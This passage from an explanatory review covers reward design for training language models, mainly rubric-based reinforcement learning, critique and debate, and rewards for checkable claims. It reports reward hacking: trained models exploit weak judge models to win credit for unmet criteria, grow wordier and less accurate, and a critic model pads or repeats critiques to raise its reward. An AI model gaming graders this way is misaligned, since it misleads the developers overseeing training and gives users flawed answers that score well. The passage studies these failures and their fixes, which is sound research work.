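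This training also leaves some of the judgement to the grader. Gunjal and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge both in training and in their main health tests, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. This is less of a concern for their gains on multiple-choice science questions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such exploitation happens. They took the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected.

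| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. All three would matter in law, where a judge could mark a criterion such as "explains why the exemption covers this call" as met because the answer mentions exemptions.

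Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained with that judge on medical questions, three leading models compared its answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

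Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or something undesirable is absent. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is only correlational, and the judges were language models. Such judges often favour long answers, though, so their preference for the shorter answers is more surprising.

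Adding negative criteria may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without their criteria for common pitfalls, perhaps because the model writing them could not anticipate the mistakes that mattered. Other methods try to make a rubric harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training, but this still requires a way to recognise bad answers that score well.

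### Critique and debate

A rubric has to list faults in advance, but a critic can look for them after reading the argument. In the simplest version, a second model searches for defeaters and a judge decides whether any succeed. In a debate, the first model can also reply. Suppose the answer concludes that the driver broke the by-law. The critic cites the statute on emergency calls, and the first model replies that the hospital had cancelled the call. The judge can then concentrate on whether the exemption covers a cancelled call, without having to know the statute already or rate the whole argument.

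This makes the judgement smaller and more specific, but someone still has to make it. The evidence suggests that models find objections more easily than they assess them. Favero and colleagues' small model wrote many useful critical questions but chose poorly among them. Lee and colleagues' models, which score whole answers, did better when they wrote a critique first, but one critique in the training data contained an objection to a piece of legal reasoning followed by approval of the same reasoning.

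A critic can also game its own reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained a judging model to write critiques similar to human ones. At first, the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model produced far too many criticisms. The paper then switched to an F1 score, which also penalises points that people had not made. Later in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final verdicts fell, so the paper added a check for repetition.

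A legal critic with a similar reward might cite every exemption it can find. Rewarding only successful objections would discourage this, but it requires a reliable judge of success and may encourage the critic to make whatever argument persuades that judge.

Critique should help most where an overlooked fact or rule decides the matter. It helps less with whether Sam should tell Nina about their father's illness. One model could argue for honesty and another for the father's right to share his own news, and both could answer every factual objection. The judge would still have to weigh honesty against the father's right.

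### Rewarding only the parts that someone can check

A more modest approach gives step rewards only for claims that a program or a careful reader can verify, such as quotations, dates and calculations. Chen and colleagues' work is a partial example. They rewarded a model for listing sentencing factors that the case facts support, which slightly improved its predictions, but a language model did the checking.

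*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a related study that based rewards on automatic checks for questions with definite answers and on rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. The study did not test whether a model can learn when only the checkable parts of an argument are scored.

The formula for the reward matters here too. Suppose a note to the council makes four checkable claims, three of them true:

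- A reward for each true claim encourages the model to add trivial ones.
- A reward for the share of true claims has the same effect, since four more true claims would raise the share from 3/4 to 7/8.
- A penalty for each false claim encourages vagueness, because the model can avoid it by writing "several visits" instead of "12 visits".

A project could prevent this by listing in advance the claims each answer must establish, such as the wording of the by-law, the number of visits and any exemption in force. But choosing those claims requires judging what is relevant, much like writing a rubric.

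Unlike rubrics and critique, this approach rewards only steps that can be scored without a disputed judgement. But it doesn't train the model to weigh reasons, and a model under pressure to be brief may leave out the weighing because it isn't rewarded.
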